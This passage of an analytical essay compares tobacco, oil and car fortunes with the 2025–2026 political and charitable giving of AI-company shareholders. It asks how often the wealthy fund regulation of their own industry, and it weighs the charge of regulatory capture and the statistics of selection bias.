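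Ford supervised these groups closely. It made a group of New York lawyers merge with a group of Yale law students to form NRDC, and it delayed a grant to Halpern's firm for more than a year, until the firm had recruited well-known lawyers to its board. Four senior members of the legal profession reviewed each group's board and its committee for choosing cases. Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group for poor families, said, "I wouldn't go to Ford for money, because I don't want their conditions."

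The Ford Foundation feared the government. Congress had questioned its president, McGeorge Bundy, about political grants in 1969. In the fall of 1970 the Internal Revenue Service suspended the tax exemption of public-interest law groups, partly because its staff suspected that such groups might serve their donors' private interests. The agency backed down after six weeks. Gerald Ford, a Michigan congressman unrelated to the carmakers, was one of the politicians who had complained.

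### Did they sue over cars?

Some of these groups did go to court over pollution from cars, usually suing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to enforce the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 1972 the Center for Law in the Public Interest, one of the seven groups on Halpern's list, represented the city of Riverside, California, in a suit over Los Angeles smog. The judge ordered the EPA to write a plan. The agency proposed rationing gasoline, which could have cut driving in the area by about 80% in the smoggiest months, but the rationing never happened.

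NRDC sued to make the EPA decide whether to limit lead in gasoline, and the agency issued limits in 1973. NRDC also argued that the EPA's limits on soot from diesel cars were too weak, while General Motors argued that they were too strict. A federal appeals court upheld the soot limits in 1981.

There is less evidence on car safety. Halpern's examples of public-interest law include a 1970 case about dangerous wheels on General Motors pickup trucks, but he does not connect it with a group that the Ford Foundation funded. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader brought the case, and the litigation group his organization opened in 1972 chose not to rely on foundation money.

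The Ford Foundation paid for lawyers who sought binding rules on cars while it still owned shares in Ford Motor, but nothing suggests that it was targeting the car industry. Its staff wanted an "antagonist of government" that would work through the courts, a phrase quoted in Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The best-known early cases of the groups it funded were against DDT and the Alaska oil pipeline, which they delayed by more than three years until Congress approved it. Any loss on Ford Motor shares would have reduced the foundation's endowment and so hurt future grantees. By 1973 Henry Ford II was the only trustee from the family and the one with an obvious personal stake in the company.

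### Henry Ford II resigns

Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976, after 33 years as a trustee. In his letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and said it was hard to see any recognition of this in its work, and harder still in the universities it supported. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* quotes his denial that he was a "hard-headed tycoon" who thought everyone in philanthropy was a socialist. He asked the trustees to consider how the foundation could "strengthen and improve" the economic system that had paid for it.

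The New York Times put the story on its front page in January 1977, and the line about capitalism became famous. Henry Ford II also wrote that the staff had become inward-looking and dismissed outside ideas. Time quotes him as saying that the foundation had been a source of "frustration and sometimes plain irritation", although he also took pride in it.

One source of irritation for Henry Ford II was the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, which his grandfather had founded. The hospital treated many poor patients and badly needed money after the city's 1967 riots. According to a family history cited in Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, Bundy repeatedly refused to help. Henry's wife, Cristina, then reminded Bundy that the old man had left $3 billion to the foundation instead of to his own children. The hospital eventually got $100 million, but Bundy made clear there would be no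 more. When Henry later said that getting the grant was like "pulling teeth", another trustee asked whether any other hospital had ever received that much.

He also objected to the grants for public-interest law firms, which were the foundation's main way of promoting regulation of car companies like the one he headed. But he seems to have cared more about control, Detroit and respect for business in general. He stayed on the board for six years after the foundation started funding the environmental lawyers.

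### Pew turns from conservative causes to the environment

Joseph N. Pew founded Sun Oil, later known as Sunoco. In 1948 four of his children started a foundation with 880,000 Sun Oil shares, worth about $50 million, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Pursuit of a Better Future*. The family added six more trusts over the next three decades. Grant recipients included the evangelist Billy Graham's organization and the Christian Anti-Communism Crusade, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pew Charitable Trusts*. One of the sons, J. Howard Pew, set up the Freedom Trust in 1957 to warn Americans about bureaucracy and socialism and promote free markets.

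The change came mostly between 1987 and 1990, more than 15 years after J. Howard's death. Detjen's *Changes At Pew Charitable Trusts* describes how Thomas Langfitt, a former neurosurgeon, replaced a president whose background was in accounting. About a year and a half later Rebecca Rimel, a former nurse, became executive director, replacing Fred Billups, a former oil executive who had been second in command for 12 years. In 1990 Joshua Reichert arrived to run the environment program.

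Pew's climate giving grew over the same period. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Pew Warms to Climate Change* traces it to a $120,000 research grant in 1988. In 1994 Pew helped create the National Environmental Trust, which campaigned for drinking-water standards and limits on pollution. In 1998 it spent $12 million to launch the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, whose staff testified to Congress and worked on climate policy. The $12 million was about 6% of the $210.9 million in grants that Pew paid the year before, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Reports*. Pew made its clearest request for a binding rule on the energy industry in 2010, when its environment group joined 30 others in urging Congress to pass a climate bill, according to InfluenceWatch.

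Pew had probably sold its stock in Sun, the oil company, by the time it launched the climate center, but it may still have owned shares when Reichert arrived. A Pew employee wrote around 2010 that Pew had sold the shares "more than 15 years ago", which would put the sale in the mid-1990s or earlier.

The Pew family stayed involved in running the trusts and was not shut out by the staff. R. Anderson Pew, a great-grandson of Sun Oil's founder, had served on the company's board and chaired the trusts' grants committee for many years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). The employee's statement about the shares was a reply to fishermen who suspected that Pew's ocean campaigns were protecting oil interests. One critic answered on the website Saving Seafood that seven of the 14 board members were still Pews. The family was therefore well placed to try to stop the environmental program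 if it had wanted to.

### The tobacco fortunes

None of the large foundations left by the Duke and Reynolds tobacco families is known for funding campaigns for cigarette taxes or advertising bans, or lawsuits against cigarette makers, though they may have made small grants that attracted no attention. This seems surprising, because tobacco kills many of its users and the evidence has been strong since the 1950s.

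James B. Duke built the American Tobacco Company, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911, and then moved into electric power. He set up the Duke Endowment in 1924, mainly with stock in his power company. He named four universities for it to support, and otherwise limited it to hospitals, orphans and rural Methodist churches in North and South Carolina. The endowment later helped pay for a program that persuaded North Carolina's hospitals to ban tobacco from their grounds. All of the state's acute-care hospitals had done so by 2009. These bans are a form of tobacco control, but the hospitals adopted them voluntarily.

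Two of the main Reynolds foundations also work only in North Carolina. The Z. Smith Reynolds Foundation, founded in 1936, has a broad mission and has funded environmental and civil-rights groups that many business owners dislike. The Kate B. Reynolds Charitable Trust, founded in 1947, spends most of its money on health care for poor people, who are more likely than others to smoke, so its staff were almost certainly aware of smoking as a health problem.

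North Carolina's dependence on tobacco is a better explanation for the Reynolds foundations' restraint in recent decades than financial exposure. Winston-Salem was home to both the cigarette company and the foundations, and a campaign for higher cigarette taxes would have angered the farmers, factory workers and politicians the foundations dealt with every week. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, moved its headquarters from Detroit to New York in 1953. Financial exposure can't explain the restraint because the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts bought all of RJR Nabisco, the tobacco company's parent, in 1989, and any foundation that still owned shares had to give them up, mostly for cash.

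The largest early foundation campaign against smoking came from outside the tobacco industry. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, whose money came from the health-products company Johnson & Johnson, spent nearly $700 million on the campaign between 1991 and 2010. Johnson & Johnson sold products that help smokers quit, so if anything its shareholders stood to gain.

Patrick Reynolds, the best-known exception in the tobacco families, acted alone. He is a grandson of the R.J. Reynolds who founded the cigarette company. His father, a heavy smoker, died of emphysema in 1964, when Patrick was a teenager. Patrick, who also smoked, sold his shares in 1979 and testified to Congress in 1986 in favor of a ban on cigarette advertising. In 1989 he started the Foundation for a Smokefree America and published a family history, *The Gilded Leaf*, with the writer Tom Shachtman. He also campaigned for cigarette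 taxes and smoking bans, and spent decades speaking in schools.

Congress never passed the advertising ban. It did ban smoking on most domestic flights by 1990, though flight attendants and health groups contributed far more to that than Reynolds did. He had inherited a few million dollars, a small part of the family fortune, and gave the cause mainly his name and his time. Like Chris Hughes, he had sold his shares seven years before he spoke out, so the rules he wanted could not reduce his wealth.

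### Why some foundations change and others don't

Trustees and staff have no personal stake in the founder's company unless they own its shares. A program officer at the Ford Foundation earned the same salary whether Ford Motor's shares rose or fell. The endowment also becomes less exposed to the company over time. Investment managers dislike keeping most of a fund in one stock, and since 1969 US law has generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting shares. A foundation that still controls a company, however, has a stake in its performance.

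A foundation's priorities also depend on the people it hires, who tend to come from universities, government and medicine and bring those professions' ideas about which problems are important. Pew's change came after a neurosurgeon and a nurse replaced an accountant and an oil executive. It is hard to tell whether the new managers changed the board's mind or the board chose them because it had already changed its mind.

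| Foundation | Source of money | Limits set by the founders | Paid for binding rules on that industry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Cars | Public welfare | Yes, through lawsuits over pollution |
| Pew | Oil | Broad for the first trust, narrow for the Freedom Trust | Yes, through environmental campaigns |
| Duke Endowment | Tobacco and electricity | Named causes in two states | None known |
| Z. Smith Reynolds | Tobacco | North Carolina | None known |
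| Kate B. Reynolds | Tobacco | Poor people and health care in North Carolina | None known |

A broad mission made the change easier at Ford, but the Z. Smith Reynolds Foundation could also have funded tobacco control under its mission and apparently chose not to. All five foundations outlived their founders, so a founder's absence alone cannot explain why they acted differently. The clearest difference is that Ford and Pew gave nationally, so they depended less than the tobacco foundations on the goodwill of people who worked in the founder's industry. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five foundations.

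### Did they betray their donors?

Conservative critics see Ford and Pew as warnings that strangers may later spend a business fortune on people who want to restrict business. William Simon, a former Treasury secretary who ran the John M. Olin Foundation, called this the "absurd financing of one's philosophical enemies". John Olin, whose money came from chemicals and ammunition, was so struck by Henry Ford II's resignation that he told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. His foundation made its last grants in 2005.

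Joel Fleishman, a Duke University professor who has written several books on foundations, replied that nobody could have departed from the Fords' intent because the Fords never recorded any. In *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, Fleishman (2018) describes Henry's feelings as "donor remorse". Henry had helped choose the outside trustees and had appointed the committee that defined the foundation's mission. In a 1973 interview he still praised that committee's report, but blamed himself for being "so stupid as a young kid" as to give up control. In a 1980s recording quoted by Capital Research Center, he still called it "a big mistake".

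The critics' best evidence concerns the hospital, which Henry Ford supported substantially during his lifetime. His wishes for it were therefore fairly clear, even though he did not write them into the foundation's charter. But this evidence supports a complaint that the foundation neglected Detroit, which the foundation has partly addressed. Since 2013 it has put nearly $380 million into the city and its surroundings, and in 2019 it elected Henry Ford III to its board. Neither the hospital dispute nor the charter suggests that the founders wanted the foundation to protect Ford Motor from regulation.

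Fleishman's reply does not work for the Freedom Trust, because J. Howard Pew did put his wishes in writing. Capital Research Center says the legal duty to follow them ended when the trust became part of the wider Pew organization, which has been a public charity since 2002. The center also objects that the Pew organization has funded opponents of oil drilling in Canada. The organization's anniversary history does not mention the Freedom Trust. Defenders of the organization can say that conditions change and that many of J. Howard's relatives sat on the board, but the relatives' agreement is not the same as his.

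## Shareholders of AI companies and what they have funded so far

The Ford Foundation's staff could pay for lawsuits over car pollution without losing any of their own money. Most people who got rich from AI companies could lose money by funding regulation of AI, because they still work at the company and own most of their shares. They also choose for themselves what to fund. Nearly all of their giving dates from 2025 and 2026, when few of them could sell much of their stock.

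### Where the wealth is

Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading in November 2026. That made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two trading days later the shares had fallen to $87.64.

In June, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14% and Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. The seven co-founders together own about 10%, and the company has put 5% into a charitable fund that it controls. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

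The co-founders' revocable pledge of 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already irrevocably given away some stock. Lichtenberg found 4.6 million of Amodei's shares in donor-advised funds, worth about $380 million at that price. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity where the donor gives up ownership immediately but recommends grants later.

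About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its share-donation program. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company's matching gifts would add $53 billion. Little of this money will be available until the restrictions on most employees' shares end, by May 17, 2027 at the latest. All seven co-founders were listed as sellers in the offering, so they may already have raised some cash.

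AI policy will have to compete with other causes for these gifts. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes non-profits in fields from global health to animal welfare preparing to ask for money. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, recalls that he and Amodei discussed which charities do the most good when they were both doctoral students.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was still a private company in the fall of 2026, worth close to $1 trillion and moving toward a stock-market listing, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expects the two companies' listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has the biggest charitable stake in OpenAI, and held about 26% of the company after a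 reorganization in 2025. The foundation's board decides how to use that stake, so its decisions reveal little about what OpenAI's employees would do with their own shares. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock to investors in October 2025.

### Why a pledge to charity rarely becomes political money

Tax and matching-gift rules encourage Anthropic's employees to give to charities rather than election campaigns. Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. US tax law treats shares given to a political committee as though the donor had sold them, so the donor owes tax on the gain. Donors owe no such tax on shares given to a 501(c)(4) group, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

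Suppose an early employee has $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing, and pays about 37% on gains, roughly the top combined rate in California:

| Where the shares go | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|
| A charity, with the 3-for-1 match | $4 million |
| A 501(c)(4) group | $1 million |
| A super PAC | About $630,000 |

The charity gets more than six times as much as the super PAC, and the employee also gets a tax deduction. Charities can't support candidates, so the pledged billions couldn't help elect legislators who would vote for an AI law. They could fund AI policy research, help with drafting the law, and a limited amount of lobbying.

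### Gifts in favor of stricter rules

Federal election filings name most people who give more than $200, along with their employers. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compiles the gifts from AI companies. In mid-October 2026 its tracker listed $5.29 million from individuals at Anthropic. Seven people had given 78% of it, all to super PACs that support candidates who favor AI regulation:

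| Donor at Anthropic | Gifts to super PACs |
|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren, technical staff | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | $1,000,000 |
| Daniel Ziegler, researcher | $790,000 |
| Jan Leike, researcher | $600,000 |
| Shauna Kravec, technical staff | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph, technical staff | $250,000 |
| Adam Jermyn, researcher | $5,000 |

Most of this went to Public First, a super PAC that works with both parties. It received Amodei's $1 million in May and about $2.2 million from Lofgren, Kravec, Leike, Joseph and Jermyn. Ziegler gave to Dream NYC, a committee that supported Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores was the main author of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report incidents.

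Anthropic's employees also gave about $780,000 directly to seven candidates. Bores received the most, followed by Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind a similar law, SB 53. Federal law lets each person give a candidate up to $7,000 across the primary and general elections, and many employees gave the maximum. A dollar given to a candidate is probably more useful than one given to a super PAC, because the candidate decides how to spend it, while a super PAC can't coordinate its spending with the campaign.

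Another $360,000 went to AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic set up for voluntary gifts from its staff. The committee was expected to support candidates of both parties. It is unclear how much its choices depend on the candidates' views about regulation, so these gifts should not count as support for stricter rules.

The people with the largest stakes gave little. Dario Amodei's $1 million was less than 0.01% of the value of his shares that spring. Among the other six co-founders, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish gave AnthroPAC $5,000 each, and Kaplan gave it $2,080. Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and Chris Olah do not appear among the Anthropic donors who gave more than $625 to any one recipient, though they may have given to groups that don't disclose their donors.

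Several OpenAI employees have donated against the side their company's president supports. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, analyzed filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that two OpenAI employees had given $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a committee that spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores, and that Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe had given $200,000 to Dream NYC. Sixteen employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores, and 17 gave $93,000 to Wiener. At Google DeepMind, the software engineer Kate Woolverton gave $250,000 to Public First.

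Conviction explains these gifts better than profit or reputation does. An OpenAI employee gains nothing at work by funding the president's opponents. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees are hard to replace and presumably have job security, which would make it easier for them to disagree in public. Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind in July over a Pentagon contract, said he gave to Wiener partly because no law made AI companies report security incidents to the federal government.

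Many of these employees also held such views before they had shares. Transformer links their giving to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and work where they will do the most good. Some joined AI companies because they thought the technology was dangerous. Leike had left OpenAI after complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

### How many employees gave

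Only a small fraction of employees appear in the filings. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given candidates more than $880,000, an average of about $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. By the end of June, 45 Anthropic employees and 16 OpenAI employees had given to Bores.

Each company employed a few thousand people at the time. If both had 4,000, about 1.8% of Anthropic's staff had given to a candidate by March, and about 1.1% had given to Bores by June, compared with 0.4% at OpenAI. Less than 0.2% of Anthropic's staff had given to one of the super PACs. These percentages are rough because staff numbers changed quickly and the filings leave out small gifts and gifts to 501(c)(4) groups.

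On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signing was free, though it carried some risk of displeasing an employer. By comparison, about 11 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are known to have given to super PACs that supported regulation.

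### Gifts against stricter rules

The largest personal gifts went to Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side of the regulation debate that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in many AI companies, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

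These three gifts against stricter rules total $75 million, about 13 times the roughly $5.8 million that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had given in support of regulation. The employees' total includes gifts to super PACs that favor regulation and counts every gift to a candidate as support for it. The filings run to June for Leading the Future, OpenAI and DeepMind and to mid-October for Anthropic, so later gifts could change the comparison. It also excludes another $25 million that the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump on all issues.

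The two sides' actual spending was much closer. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that "pro-safety" committees had spent nearly $28 million by late June and their opponents $22 million. Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group behind Public First, had many other sources of money. In June it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic itself, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. AI-company shareholders could be among its unnamed donors, and among those of Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) partner of Leading the Future.

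### What the money bought

The two sides spent the most on Bores's primary in Manhattan. Pro-regulation committees spent $19 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, probably because it covers only the Public First and Leading the Future networks. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had support from neither network but benefited from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg.

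Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". But he also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so the $27 million may have made little difference to how the district's representative will vote on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to fear writing AI rules without the industry, while Public First wanted those who wrote strong rules to expect help.

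Both networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI.

OpenAI's employees may have achieved more by arguing with their managers. In May they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's links to Leading the Future. Around the same time they objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. The timing suggests that the employees had some influence, although OpenAI also faced outside criticism.

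### Anthropic's own $40 million

Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action came from company funds, not from any shareholder. Together they are 40 times as large as the personal gift from Amodei, who runs the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. A founder in that position can support regulation through the company while other shareholders bear most of the cost.

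Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on research and public education and other donors' money on campaigns.

Anthropic has more legal freedom to make such gifts than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly. But its managers have wide discretion over how to measure success. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University as saying that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

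### Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz

Two early investors in Anthropic were funding work on AI risk before the company existed. Both were already rich from other businesses, so they are only partly own-industry donors, but AI shares may now make up much of their wealth or their foundations' assets.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. He had earlier invested in DeepMind. The size of his current stake in Anthropic is not public, and he could lose a great deal under strict rules.

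Tallinn supports groups that have asked for some of the strictest rules. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Tallinn has also donated for many years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to halt such work.

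Tallinn paid for only part of that work. The Future of Life Institute got most of its endowment from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency developer. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic also helped the company build the kind of AI that these groups want to stop. Still, among known donors, he comes closest to funding efforts to halt AI development while owning shares in a company that would have to stop its work.

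In early 2025 Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake then worth about $500 million into a non-profit. They can no longer profit personally from those shares, but a rule that hurt Anthropic would leave less money for their philanthropy. Most of that philanthropy goes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving has paid for policy research and staff more than for campaigns. In 2019 it provided $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose research includes export controls. It also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in Congress and government agencies. Critics see these placements as a way for a donor with AI investments to influence officials. Coefficient Giving is also the main donor to the publication Transformer,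 though anyone can check Transformer's totals against the official filings.

### How much would the rules bind the donors' own companies?

A donor's sacrifice depends heavily on which rule the money supports. The possible rules range from publishing a safety plan to stopping work altogether:

| Rule | Likely effect on Anthropic | Who has asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | Very small | Public First Action, Anthropic, OpenAI |
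| Export controls on AI chips | Probably a gain | Public First Action, Anthropic |
| Compulsory outside audits | Small to moderate | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Licensing, or power to block a model | Potentially large | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Enforced delay between models | Large, though less so if rivals must wait too | Amodei |
| A halt | Enormous | Groups that Tallinn supports |

Disclosure laws are the easiest for Anthropic to accept because it already publishes safety plans and test results, though a law would prevent it from stopping. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

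Export controls mainly restrict companies that sell advanced chips and the Chinese developers that want them. Anthropic can still buy chips in the United States, and the controls weaken its Chinese competitors. Anthropic also wants the government to act against "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Such action would directly protect Anthropic's investment. Both measures may be good for national security, but supporting them is not evidence that a donor will accept a loss.

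When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift in February, it listed the aims of Public First Action, which included transparency, chip controls, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a federal law that would override state laws only if it were stronger. Most of these would put little burden on Anthropic. The personal gifts to Public First therefore mainly supported candidates who favored fairly light rules.

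This greatly reduces the estimated cost of Amodei's gift. At Kang's rate for energy lobbying, $1 million raises a law's chances of passing by 0.4 percentage points. The expected loss on his stake, worth $14.2 billion at the spring 2026 price, was therefore about $5.7 million if the law would cut Anthropic's value by 10%, but only about $57,000 if it would cut the value by 0.1%.

By July, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". It called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. This was a considerable change from 2024, when it asked California to narrow the enforcement that Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have allowed before any harm occurred. Anthropic then gave an amended version tentative support, but the governor vetoed it.

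Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period could be expensive for Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to fall behind competitors if it fails. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. If a 90-day wait delayed another quarter of growth at that rate, the company would take in about $7.6 billion less that quarter. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models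 and improving them in other ways.

Mowshowitz reads the stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept evaluators inside the company but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. This position is similar to the millionaires' argument for a tax on all rich people, and it is consistent for the same reasons. But it means Amodei's proposal costs Anthropic nothing until Congress passes it. He has made no known personal gift to support the proposal since publishing it.

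### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules for their own benefit.

Anthropic had answered a similar charge in February. It wrote that effective rules would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency laws should cover only developers of the most powerful models. SB 53 fits that description. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it is poorly suited to raising small companies' costs.

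The charge is stronger for audits and licensing. If compliance cost every covered company $10 million a year, that would be about 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but only 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. A licensing office might also listen most to the companies it dealt with most often. Export controls help Anthropic more directly, whatever its reasons for supporting them.

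Sacks's charge applies less well to the proposed waiting period, because the company with the strongest new model would have to wait first while weaker competitors used the time to catch up. Anthropic was at or near the front of the industry in November 2026, so it would often have to wait. It would benefit if it fell behind, or if officials enforced the rule more strictly against others.

The Campaign Legal Center, which works to limit the influence of money in politics, objects to the spending by both sides. It treats this as one "influence operation" by people who want to choose their own rules, and counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 elections. The center compares this with spending by the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. It wants fuller disclosure of donors and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending by companies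 and billionaires.

Supporters of regulation can reply that they are pushing in the direction most voters already favor. Anthropic cites a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But the poll doesn't show which rules people want, and a company that pays for the campaign has a better chance of influencing the details. The center's description lists OpenAI among the companies that gave, but OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated in June that the company had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate.

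OpenAI also described the Brockmans' gifts as personal and said that no outside group speaks for it. But a month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied this. Leamer also said that other people dealt with the funders, so he may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane gave advice when the super PAC was starting.

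In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign urging Congress to override state AI laws, when there was no comprehensive federal law to replace them. Success would have immediately meant fewer binding rules on the companies that Leading the Future's donors own. Leading the Future says it supports sensible national rules, and argues that a "patchwork" of state laws would be hard for companies to follow and would slow American innovation. This concern is reasonable, especially for small companies that operate in many states.

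Leading the Future's more recent support for state laws is hard to take as proof that its position has changed. It endorsed the RAISE Act in 2026, after New York had enacted it and after the group had spent millions to defeat the act's author. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after the Illinois legislature had passed it.

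## How often wealthy people act against the interest of their own industry

Election filings show that less than 0.2% of Anthropic's staff gave to a super PAC that favors AI regulation. Whether that is unusually low depends on how often people who got rich in other industries have funded efforts to regulate them. Nobody has measured this directly. The best substitutes are surveys of rich people, a study of the 100 richest Americans, and counts from a few small groups.

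### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

People remember the Rockefellers, the Sandlers and Derek Webb because what they did was unusual. Newspapers don't report when an oil heir gives nothing to a climate campaign, so the well-known cases make such donors seem more common than they are. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

Suppose an industry makes 1,000 people rich. Ten of them fund efforts to regulate the industry, 300 fund efforts to fight regulation, and 690 do neither. Journalists write about all ten supporters but only 30 of the opponents. A reader who counts the people in those articles would estimate that 25% (10 of 40) fund regulation. The true rate is 1%, and reading more articles of the same kind would not correct the estimate.

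A reliable count would have to list every fortune made in one industry and check what each owner did. Nobody appears to have published such a count for oil fortunes and climate policy. It would be hard to make because some groups don't name their donors and many oil families sold their shares long ago. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count the Rockefellers as one fortune or more than 70.

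Even a complete list can leave the rate very uncertain if it is short. Imagine a list of 20 American oil fortunes on which only two, the Rockefellers' and the Pews', had paid for rules on the industry. The obvious estimate is 10%. But if the true rate is *p*, and each owner decides independently, then

*chance of finding two or more = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹*

When *p* is 1.2%, this chance is about 2.5%, so two cases would be a surprise. When *p* is 32%, finding as few as two would be equally surprising. By the usual statistical standard, two cases in 20 therefore fit any true rate from about 1% to 32%. The same method gives these ranges for other counts:

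| Cases found | Fortunes on the list | Simple estimate | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 20 | 200 | 10% | 6% to 15% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 2% |

Two of the five foundations compared earlier, Ford and Pew, paid for rules on their founders' industries, so the top row applies to them. The true rate is more uncertain than that wide range implies, because the range accounts only for chance and not for Ford and Pew being on the list partly because they are famous.

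### Stated support for taxes and for regulation

Surveys avoid much of the selection problem because they reach people who have never done anything newsworthy. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright 2013) analyzes one of the few surveys to reach the very rich, a 2011 pilot in the Chicago area. The 83 respondents came from roughly the richest 1% of Americans and had a median wealth of about $7.5 million. Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the general public. With so few respondents, the true figure for people like them could be anywhere from about 10% to 27%.

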